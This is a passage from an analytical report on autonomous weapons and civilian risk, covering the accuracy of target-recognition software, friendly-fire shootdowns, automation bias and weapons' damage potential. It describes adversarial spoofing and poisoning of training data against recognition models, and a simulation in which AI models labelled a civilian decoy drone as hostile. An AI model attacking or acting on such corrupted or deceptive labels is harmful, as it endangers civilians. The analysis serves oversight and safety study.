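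The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to the Kyiv Independent's summary, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's accuracy was about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. These figures are dated, and newer versions may well do better. The comparison with people was uncertain even then. Manson said the Maven team had long lacked a human baseline and struggled to establish whether the algorithms were better or worse than analysts. The summary also gives no figure for soldiers identifying tanks in snow, though their accuracy was presumably below 84% too.

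These figures measure only *s* in the formula, the share of tanks that the software identifies correctly. They don't measure *f*, so they can't show how dangerous a weapon would be to the people around its targets. Software that recognises only 30% of tanks in snow might hardly ever label a tractor as a tank, which would make it a poor weapon but a fairly safe one, or it might make that mistake constantly.

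Retraining worked in Ukraine because the Americans had satellites overhead, willing companies and some time. Manson pointed out that in the opening days of a war, a force hoping to use AI for speed would need algorithms suited to the terrain and the enemy's equipment. At that point, developers have the fewest images of the war, and many civilians have not yet fled.

### What newer tests have found

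Researchers have recently begun to test recognition from drones much more systematically. *AegisBench* (2026) tested how well three detectors found people in aerial images of the kind rescue teams use. In rain, the detectors lost at most 11% of their recall, the share of the people present that a detector finds. In low light, they found nobody. A buyer who saw only the rain results might wrongly conclude that the software coped well with bad conditions in general.

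Which software errors kill civilians depends on what the software is used for. Failing to detect a person is harmless to that person if the weapon targets people, but dangerous if it targets trucks and is supposed to hold fire when someone is nearby. In the dark, for example, a thermal camera can still detect a truck's warm engine while an ordinary camera used to check for bystanders finds no one, so the weapon can still attack without its safeguard.

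Training methods have improved. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) cites a comparison in which training on bad-weather images generally worked better than cleaning up the images before detection. It also describes experiments in which detectors did better when they used several frames or combined different kinds of sensor. These methods address weaknesses Maven had in its early years, when it judged frames one at a time and had learned mostly from desert footage.

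Better detection can come with more false alarms. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) presents a method for recognising objects from drones in haze, fog, snow and darkness. In its dense-fog example, the method detected real objects much better than a rival method but also made more false detections. That is a good trade for a rescue team, because checking an empty patch of ground takes only a few minutes. With an autonomous weapon, the extra false detections could kill civilians, because nobody checks them before the weapon attacks.

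Some tests now measure this directly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tests drone detection at ten levels of fog and tracks missed objects, false positives and confidence scores. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) compare detectors of military objects on separate greyscale, thermal, night-vision and obscured datasets they created. Graded tests like these are more useful to a commander than a single figure for "adverse conditions", because they could support a rule such as forbidding a weapon's use in fog above a certain density. However, the rescue and fog studies test only whether software can find a person or a drone. Deciding whether a person is a combatant is harder, and good detection results don't carry over to it.

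Accounts from people close to military programmes are less encouraging than the research. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the US drones she had investigated. After retraining on many images of Chinese vessels, Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but spray on a drone boat's only lens could interrupt the tracking. She attributed part of the trouble to late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the software onto drones from different companies.

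AI models have improved greatly since the Maven figures appeared. A cheap attack drone benefits less from this than software in a data centre, because the drone's software has to run on a small onboard computer and work from whatever images its camera can capture while moving fast. These hardware limits will probably ease, but images of new enemy equipment may remain scarce because armies change their vehicles and paint during a war.

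### What a correct label leaves out

Even software with perfect recognition could not determine whom a weapon may lawfully attack. It labels people and objects by appearance, but legal protection often depends on what a person is doing or is no longer able to do.

Software might correctly identify a man as a soldier when killing him would be a crime. A soldier is not a lawful target if he clearly shows that he intends to surrender, stops fighting and doesn't try to escape. Developers could train software to recognise raised hands or a white flag, but some soldiers surrender by dropping their weapons and lying down, which from above can look much like taking cover. The law also protects a soldier whose wounds have left him unable to fight. On a thermal camera he appears as a motionless warm shape, as do a sniper and a sleeping farmer.

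Clothing does not reliably show whether someone is a lawful target, because army medics wear uniforms but are protected, and some fighters wear civilian clothes. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting, so the same person may be a lawful target in the morning but not in the evening. A camera tripod, drainpipe or long-handled tool that someone is carrying can also look like a weapon from a distance.

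Design choices can make the ambiguity worse. Maven's developers considered whether to mark a detected person on the screen by drawing a box around him or covering him with a blob. Manson told Hendrix that a blob might hide whether the person had a weapon or something else on his shoulder. An analyst can ask to see the image without the marking, but an autonomous weapon whose software has only a class called "person" has no further detail to use, however clear the image is.

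Vehicles raise similar problems because their shape doesn't show whether they are lawful targets. A pickup truck may carry ammunition on one trip and vegetables on the next, and a fuel tanker may supply both an army and a hospital. Such a vehicle, like the gas station at Zaporizhzhia, is a lawful target only if it contributes to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage.

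Rowe proposes using software that can explain its labels. In his example, a program labels a truck as military because its colour and size match. A reviewer could notice from this explanation that the program ignored the licence plate and the manufacturer's logo, which would have identified the truck as a commercial model. He says that neural networks are bad at giving such explanations and that militaries are already using them. His proposal also needs a reviewer with enough time to read the explanation, and an autonomous weapon by definition has no such reviewer at the moment of attack. The explanations could still help developers find recurring errors in the software before anyone deploys it.

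Maven's trouble with damaged tanks is another example. A tank without a turret still looks like a tank, but it can no longer fight, and the people around it may be medics or villagers. Software that still labels the wreck a target would send a second munition towards them.

A building's use can change while its appearance stays much the same. On February 28, 2026, a US Tomahawk missile struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing at least 168 people. Air Force Times reported that the building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, until a wall separated it from the rest between 2013 and 2016. People briefed on preliminary findings said US Central Command had based the target coordinates on old intelligence. The Tomahawk was not an autonomous weapon, and former military officials blamed people rather than AI. But the case shows how much can depend on knowing that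 a building has become a school, which shape recognition would not reveal.

More capable software could close part of this gap. It might follow a person for several minutes, combine video with intercepted radio signals, or check a map of hospitals and schools before allowing an attack. But a small drone cannot get some of the missing facts, and human pilots looking at the same video would lack them too. A pilot who is unsure can wait, ask someone on the ground or call off the attack, but a weapon can do this only if its designers have given it a usable measure of its uncertainty.

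Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Recognition software has to represent doubt as a confidence score, and the Air Force program gave its wrong answers scores that indicated near certainty. A weapon with that flaw could be programmed to follow the rule by holding fire when its score is low, and still attack a civilian it had misidentified.

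The risk of mistaking civilians for targets is much lower for some types of target than for others. Few civilian objects look like a battle tank or a missile in flight, so appearance is a fairly good guide to whether those objects are military. It is a worse guide for trucks and worse still for people. A weapon limited to intact tanks could still kill a wounded crew or bystanders, but it would not have to classify people as fighters or civilians from their silhouettes.

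### Deception and corrupted training data

In war, an enemy will deliberately try to make recognition fail, in addition to the distribution shift that happens without anyone intending it. Camouflage is the oldest method, and it still works. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of Aero Center, the Ukrainian company behind the claimed test near Bakhmut, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks automatic targeting would suit a large offensive against targets in the open.

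Camouflage mainly protects the forces that use it, but it can indirectly endanger civilians. If an army hides its supplies in ordinary vans, the attacker can avoid missing them by training its software to accept vans as targets or by lowering the confidence level the software needs to identify a target. Either change makes the software more likely to mistake a civilian van for a target.

A more direct danger is Flournoy's example of an adversary spoofing a weapon's vision system so that it attacks a civilian vehicle. She warned that such deaths would damage American credibility and moral authority, which an adversary might want. Spoofing could also make a force waste munitions. Researchers have demonstrated the underlying weakness in civilian systems. ARI cites an experiment in which small changes to a stop sign led an image-recognition system to label it confidently as a speed-limit sign,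 and others in which self-driving cars swerved towards oncoming traffic. A person would have read the sign correctly, so the changes exploited features that affect the software but not a human driver.

These demonstrations prove that the weakness is real, but not how likely it is to cause an error in a particular weapon. An attacker can often experiment with a commercial system for as long as they like, while an army's recognition software is supposed to be secret. That secrecy may not last long. Ukrainian experts have already read target-recognition code from Russian drones that came down intact, and anyone with a working copy of an enemy's software can look for the cases it gets wrong.

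Decoys can also fool models that explain their reasoning in words. In the simulation *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), general-purpose AI models directed drones defending an area and used pictures to classify whether approaching drones were hostile. Some pictures showed civilian drones as decoys, and each of the three models that could interpret images mislabeled a decoy at least once. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled a civilian drone hostile because of its "clear quadcopter design with propeller guards", features that many harmless drones share. These were small models from 2025, and the published responses are examples that don't show how often such errors occur. They illustrate a limit of Rowe's remedy, because a fluent explanation can accompany a wrong label. A person reading the explanation might have caught this mistake, but the defending drones would have acted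 on the label.

ARI concludes that people must stay in or on the loop because they can recognise tricks that deceive algorithms. A person would recognise the altered road sign, but is less likely to recognise a deception designed for human eyes, such as a well-built dummy tank. Human oversight also helps only if the person sees the image in time to intervene.

An enemy can also interfere much earlier, by corrupting the training data. If the corrupted examples label a type of civilian vehicle as military, the finished software will repeat the mistake wherever it detects that vehicle. ARI argues that neither the operator nor the system could detect this in real time, because the software would be working as trained. Its confidence scores would look normal. Flournoy notes that corrupted data could instead degrade a weapon or make it shut down, which would be a military problem but a much smaller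 danger to civilians.

Training data can also be wrong without an enemy's interference. Maven first relied on volunteers from the armed services to label its images, and Manson said their work was poor and inconsistent. Some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures. The programme then tried a series of companies, with mixed success, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. A careless labeller who marks farm trucks as military does the same kind of damage as a saboteur, though probably less consistently. Labelling on that scale also involves many people, which gives a saboteur more chances to interfere.

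Developers have the best chance of finding such faults if they test the software before the weapon enters service, using images from a separate, trusted source. If the test images come from the same corrupted collection as the training images, the software will appear to pass. Even a test with clean images can miss a narrow fault. Software that mislabels only one model of ambulance might score almost perfectly on a hundred thousand images if that ambulance appears in three of them.

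## Why do human supervisors fail to stop a wrong attack?

A supervisor who notices a recognition error in time can prevent it from killing anyone. But soldiers were supervising the US Army's Patriot air-defence system when it shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an airliner with 290 people aboard, even though their radar data was largely accurate.

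Only the people on the airliner were civilians, but the Patriot crews had the same task as anyone supervising a weapon near civilians, which is to notice within seconds or minutes that an object is mislabeled on the screen.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control van. Its computer classifies each object the radar tracks and, according to MIT Technology Review, shows the results to the operators as icons. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch (a person "in the loop"). In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it (a person "on the loop").

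John Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Commanders would have tolerated a high risk of error in a nuclear war. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is more traffic and an object's identity is often ambiguous. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance telling units not to use the automatic mode.

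That changed with the Gulf War of 1991, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of the defence. According to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, Patriots in automatic mode began reacting to false targets on 18 January, two days before the first real missile attack in the area. Soldiers had no part in the decision to fire until units switched to a manual mode. Yet Hawley says the Army came out of the war with too much faith in the automatic mode. He warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, and a specialist on the Army's investigation of the 2003 shootdowns later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

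In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, says that a Patriot computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The descending Tornado met the computer's criteria, which were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

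The operators were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. They queried the object's IFF (identification friend or foe), a device that answers with a coded signal, and got no reply. They then fired in what they took to be self-defence, as their rules allowed. The object was an aircraft, and its pilot and navigator died instantly.

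The board said the crew had about one minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The board had witness statements and the jet's data recorder, so its figure is probably more reliable, although the two figures may not measure the same interval.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it once its flight path changed. But the crew believed the symbol identifying it as a missile, so they thought waiting would let the missile come closer. The Army had also trained them to fire early and trust the system. They had little to check the symbol against, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the air traffic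 would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

The missing IFF reply made the misidentification more convincing. The British board concluded that the Tornado's IFF device had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. US Central Command also blamed the device and found no negligence by the crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The board also listed other causes, including the broad criteria, the training and the missing communications. These would have endangered any other aircraft whose IFF had failed.

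On 24 March, a Patriot radar south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon that another battery had mistaken the Tornado for. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reports that the missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. This time the pilot misidentified the target, on evidence that was accurate but incomplete. A radar was tracking the jet, but the pilot did not know it was friendly.

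StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) says the Patriot crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. If so, nobody was at the controls to notice that the radar was tracking a friendly F-16. The report is brief and cites no sources, and accounts conflict over how the computer had classified the jet.

**The F/A-18.** After the loss of the Tornado, commanders added a safeguard meant to give people a second look before firing. Batteries left their computers in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready.

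On 2 April, a false ballistic-missile track appeared on Patriot screens near Karbala. Hawley attributes it to electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to ready their launchers, intending only to prepare, according to Hawley. The officer either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which readying a launcher amounted to an order to fire. The interceptor's seeker, searching for the nonexistent missile, found an F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

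The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from Central Command. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which labelled it a missile too. Seconds later, another battery reported the same thing. Each report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts differ on whether the officer meant to fire, but in both, everyone believed the missile was real.

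The second battery's report should have carried less weight. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could create "ghost tracks" of missiles. If that happened here, the two batteries agreed because they shared a fault, and their agreement was not evidence of a missile.

Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He also doubts they knew they had fired at an aircraft. Central Command's spokeswoman eventually said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

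### Why a rare error became likely

Even a very rare Patriot failure could lead to deadly shootdowns like these, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The board reported that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the 30 days of the campaign, and that about 60 Patriot units were deployed. It estimated that these units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft.

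A rough calculation supports this. If each of the 41,000 flights had passed within view of each of the 60 batteries once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and the two shootdowns would amount to fewer than one per million. The real number of observations is unknown, because many flights never came near most of the batteries and others passed the same one repeatedly.

The record looks much worse as a share of engagements. Of 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine were against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were wrong. As in the earlier calculation about civilians and combatants, this share was high because real targets were scarce, with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

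Given these numbers, an operator who approved every launch would have been right nine times out of eleven, and one who hesitated over a real missile might have let it kill people. Trusting the computer was therefore a reasonable habit, and most operators could go through the whole war without facing a case where that trust was fatal.

The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly. Training exercises had already revealed the problem, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had permanently fixed it. It also found that air-defence systems shared data much less well than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Operators therefore often lacked the information they needed to overrule the computer.

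### Iran Air Flight 655

In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes acted on the wrong altitude for an aircraft, even though the ship's computer had the right one. The Vincennes was a cruiser with Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and ships and helps the crew direct weapons at them. On 3 July, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used.

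The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's recordings. A sailor checking the aircraft's IFF picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because his equipment was still receiving signals from the area where he had first pointed it and did not follow the airliner. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings, which seemed to confirm that it was hostile.

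Another sailor then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his console would have shown it climbing. The officer in charge of air defence passed this on to the captain, Will Rogers, without checking his own console. The officer later said of the sailors, "I had no reason to doubt them." Rogers was busy with the gunboats, and the large screen he was watching could not show altitude. He had known about the aircraft for about four minutes, but General George Crist, the head of Central Command, judged that Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

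A person was in the loop at every stage. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to do that, and the captain personally decided to fire.

Investigators never fully explained the false report of a descent. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack disregard information that doesn't fit. Ding describes another possibility, based on a reconstruction by a Navy captain, Kristen Ann Dotterway. The ships' computers may have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received correct data on the American aircraft, which was descending. Or the sailor may have read the shrinking distance as a falling altitude. Confusion over the numbers could have started the false report, and scenario fulfillment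 could explain why nobody checked it.

Senior officers disagreed about whether a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, considered this unlikely. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the crew would still have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile", and that a climbing aircraft could also have attacked from that distance. If Crowe was right, the rule of treating unidentified aircraft as hostile contributed more to the deaths than any misread number. But Rogers had refused a request to fire at 20 miles because he lacked electronic evidence of a threat. He was still weighing evidence then, so a report that the aircraft was climbing might well have mattered.

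Crowe's first public statement had also been wrong. He had said the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, but the investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor. Without the ship's recordings, the crew's mistaken account might have gone uncorrected.

### What makes supervision so hard

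**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In a 2007 study, Hawley partly blames it for the Patriot shootdowns, but he traces it to the Army rather than to careless operators. Tests had shown that the Patriot could confuse aircraft with missiles, but this information never reached the training courses. The courses taught crews to trust the system "without question", and crews who had never heard of the fault were unlikely to look for it.

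Experiments have found the same tendency in people who are under no threat. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, in some cases with advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public making decisions without real consequences, so the results may not apply to trained crews. But they suggest that a short introduction to AI could make operators trust it more without making them better at spotting errors.

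In a laboratory experiment for *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students carry out a simulated flying task. All of the students had accurate instruments, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students with only the instruments missed about 3% of the same events. When the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The students could have avoided these errors by reading their instruments, whereas the Tornado's attackers had no such reliable source to consult.

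On the Vincennes, by contrast, officers trusted one another's reports over accurate data on their consoles. A general instruction to trust machines less might have prevented the loss of the Tornado, but it would not have helped Flight 655. Supervisors need to know when a particular system is likely to be wrong, which takes much more experience than learning a rule about trust.

**Long monitoring** weakens operators' attention and skill. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre after the shootdowns, described a Patriot operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that nobody can stay highly alert for long when nothing unusual is happening. When something does happen, operators who have been watching a machine work are slower to notice it and take over than people who have been doing the work themselves.

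Supervisors' skills also fade or never develop. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft "have atrophied". Hawley adds that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions and moved crews on before they became proficient. Automation had made the job look easier, but supervising the system required a deeper understanding of how it worked.

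**Lack of time** makes every other weakness worse. A person with an hour can telephone headquarters, ask for a second opinion or simply watch what the object does next. The crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute at most, and the captain of the Vincennes had about the same while fighting a separate battle. Both crews also believed they would die if they waited too long. Supervisors of a weapon that hunts trucks would usually have less to fear from a delay, since they might only miss a truck. They could lose this advantage if they had to supervise dozens of weapons at once, or if commanders judged them by how quickly they approved attacks.

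**Displays** can omit facts a supervisor needs. An icon for an anti-radiation missile does not show how broad the criteria for that label are, or how narrowly an object met them. On the Vincennes, the consoles showed the airliner's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, sometimes on scratch paper, during combat. Ding recounts that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis, had pushed unsuccessfully in the 1970s for a display of altitude changes.

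The designers could get advice from people who knew combat, including Jaffe, who had served on warships in Vietnam. Ding attributes the design's flaws to the Navy and its contractor fixing the requirements early and asking sailors for their views late, when changes had become expensive. He finds the same problem in the 2017 collision between the destroyer John S. McCain and a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The destroyer's crew had trouble with touch-screen steering controls and ignored fault warnings on displays that were hard to read.

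### Does a person in the loop make a weapon safe?

These cases show that having a person in the loop is not enough to make a weapon safe. The captain of the Vincennes chose to fire, as did the F-16 pilot and, according to the British board, the crew that shot down the Tornado. The F/A-18 case is the only one of the four in which a missile may have been launched without anyone intending it.

People can also make such mistakes with modern equipment. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was preparing to land on its carrier, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 near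 the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. The pilot ejected safely. These incidents are weak evidence about automated weapons because the role of automation in them is not yet clear, but they are a reminder that human judgement does not reliably prevent mistaken attacks.

Supervisors probably do prevent some wrong attacks. Investigators study the attacks that people failed to stop, while a false track that an operator dismisses may be recorded only as a line in a log. Ding notes that pilots feared the Patriot because its radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often. Only two of those aircraft were shot down, so operators may have prevented other shootdowns, although the software may also have corrected itself. Without a count of the false tracks that people rejected, nobody can calculate how much protection supervisors gave.

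How much a supervisor helps depends on whether they have information that the software lacks. Suppose the software picks a wrong target in one of every 100 attacks. A supervisor who catches nine in ten of these errors would reduce the rate to one in 1,000. But if the supervisor sees only the software's label, the errors will look just like correct identifications, and the rate will stay close to one in 100. The danger is greater still if commanders assume the lower rate and use the weapon where they otherwise would not.

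The Pentagon required "positive human control" of systems like the Patriot but never clearly defined it, and officials treated the requirement as met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". Hawley, who saw this happen with the Patriot, thinks a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into a fully automatic one, whatever the official description. People who approve targets proposed by software, as in Gaza and Iran, may also lack real control.

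### What the changes to Patriot achieved

The usual reply is that these were failures of a particular system, and that the military can restore human control with better training, better displays and less use of automatic modes. The Defense Science Board took this view and recommended giving operators more control over firing, which would require new software, new displays and training on confusing situations. This is a reasonable answer to the Tornado case, because a crew that could see more of the airspace and was more willing to wait would probably have held its fire.

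The quickest changes had mixed results. Putting the launchers on standby was meant to restore human control, but it contributed to the loss of the F/A-18 because the officer who gave the order misunderstood what it would do. The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The batteries launched no more missiles in the campaign, but Iraq also fired no more ballistic missiles that they needed to stop. Hawley considers it lucky that they never had to rely on permission coming in time.

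The Army made deeper changes to the Patriot's software and tested them in 2006. It also tried out a new coordination centre, because it had decided that two people in a van could no longer safely manage an air battle. Hawley's team observed the test and found that friendly-fire shootdowns, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had not reached the required standard beforehand, and Hawley warned that poor preparation undermined the results, so the test does not prove that the new software or the new centre was useless. But an Army evaluation concluded that the upgraded system required more of its operators than the Army's normal training could provide, which is a serious problem for any plan that relies on those operators.

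By 2017 the Army had accepted that the Patriot is sometimes wrong, which Hawley considered perhaps the most important improvement. It had added oversight of firing decisions, and it taught operators to question the computer's classifications and had them practise on incidents like those of 2003. But it had not made training much longer, and crews still changed jobs before becoming experts. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. These results suggest that the reforms helped more in familiar situations than in unexpected ones, where a supervisor matters most.

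Ding doubts that training could have helped much, since even experienced operators would have had little time or information for overruling the Patriot. He would involve operators from the start of software development, when designers can still change a confusing display or a bad default. He cites the flight-planning software that the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed a serious loading problem within 12 hours. The example supports listening to users, but a Patriot crew would not have the hours that the planners had to recover from a fault.

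Hawley thinks that training and design both matter, but he no longer expects them to make supervision reliable. He also does not want the Army to abandon automatic modes. Operators who insisted on checking each missile in a large ballistic salvo could be overwhelmed, and people on the ground would die. The Army can therefore give crews more control over attacks on aircraft, where waiting a minute may reveal a mistake, but much less control over attacks on the missiles that led it to use the automatic mode.

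## How much harm can a faulty weapon do before anyone stops it?

A supervisor who misses a weapon's first wrong attack may still prevent the next one. After the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, the Air Force could forbid the batteries to fire without its permission. If nobody had been able to reach the batteries, they could have repeated the error until they ran out of missiles.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that militaries should ask both how often an autonomous weapon will fail and how much damage it could do before a person regains control. He calls that possible damage the weapon's "damage potential".

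### What damage potential depends on

The damage a faulty weapon could do depends partly on its warhead and what it attacks. A weapon that targets people is more dangerous to civilians than one that targets only radars. The damage also depends on how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how large an area it can reach, and how long people take to notice the failure and act. Copies of a weapon usually run the same software, so Scharre also counts the damage that all the copies in use could do if they failed together.

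He gives no formula, but his reasoning comes to roughly this:

wrong attacks = faulty weapons in use × attacks per hour × hours until someone stops them

A faulty weapon can't make more attacks than its ammunition allows. Suppose a drone carries six missiles, and a fault makes it fire one at a wrong target every ten minutes. If a supervisor stops it after 20 minutes, it will have made about two wrong attacks. If nobody can stop it, it will make six, and ten drones with the same fault will make 60.

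Scharre compares four radar-hunting weapons, two real and two hypothetical. He assumes that all four use the same sensor and recognition software, and that the software starts mistaking friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Who selects each target | Time in the air | Wrong targets before someone can react |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A person, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One at most |
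| Harpy, a munition that circles and searches | The weapon | More than 2.5 hours | One at most |
| Semi-autonomous drone (hypothetical) | A person, during the flight | Hours | Probably one |
| Autonomous drone (hypothetical) | The weapon | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

The HARM and the Harpy can each destroy only one object, but the Harpy has over 30 times as long to find a wrong target, and some accounts say it can stay in the air for up to nine hours. A pilot firing a HARM can consider whether a particular radar is in a town, while the Harpy's operator can only judge whether attacking radars is acceptable across a whole area. Just Security wrote in 2021 that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly where or when it will strike.

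Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, but he worries that its rare failures could be much larger. That possibility alone doesn't settle which weapon is safer. Suppose a semi-autonomous drone makes one wrong attack in every 100 missions, while an autonomous one fails once in 1,000 missions but makes six wrong attacks when it does. Over 1,000 missions, the semi-autonomous drone makes about ten wrong attacks and the autonomous drone about six. A commander might still prefer the semi-autonomous drone, because six wrong attacks in one afternoon could destroy a village or start a war.

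### Eight shells in two seconds

In October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla, a South African army training ground. The gun, an Oerlikon with two 35 mm barrels, could operate under computer control. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) reported the next day that the gun swung wildly and fired hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer tried to stop it.

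South Africa's defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, later gave a very different account, reported in *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008). He said that just after technicians had repaired the gun, it swung 90 degrees to the left and fired eight shells in two seconds. If he was right, nobody had time to recognise the fault and reach a switch.

Early suspicion fell on the software. Engadget's *Software glitch investigated as possible cause of deadly robot cannon incident* (2007) noted that the gun was running fully automatically, which its designers had apparently not intended, and that Oerlikon had reportedly played no part in its upgrades. MountainRunner's *Robot kills 9, injuries 14* quotes a defence force spokesman as saying that the computerised gun seemed to have jammed before it "opened fire uncontrollably". It also quotes a suspicion that the military took shortcuts in approving the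 upgrades because its purchasing agency allocated money one year at a time.

A military board of inquiry and a police investigation both blamed a mechanical failure instead. The connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. A technical committee found that a pin had failed on a similar weapon in another country, and Lekota said the manufacturer had never told South Africa about that failure.

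The mechanical explanation is stronger. The early suspicions came before the inquiry finished, and the fault had a precedent. A gun that is already firing when its mount breaks loose will hit the people beside it even if no software selects them. But the board of inquiry belonged to the defence force, which had an interest in finding that none of its people were negligent. Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, was sure that someone had been negligent. He said the evidence suggested that the gun lacked end-stops, which keep a gun from turning outside a set arc and cut its power if it starts to turn past the limit.

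Lohatla is better evidence about how quickly a faulty weapon can kill than about target-selection software, on which it is poor evidence, although people sometimes cite it as an early case of a robot killing its own side. A metal stop limiting the gun's swing probably could have prevented the deaths, which no supervisor could have done once the gun began to move.

### The missile that found a fishing boat

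On 1 July 2016, a Taiwanese patrol ship in harbour at Kaohsiung accidentally launched a Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile, with a live warhead. The missile flew out to sea and hit a Taiwanese fishing boat, killing the captain, Huang Wen-chung, and injuring three of his crew.

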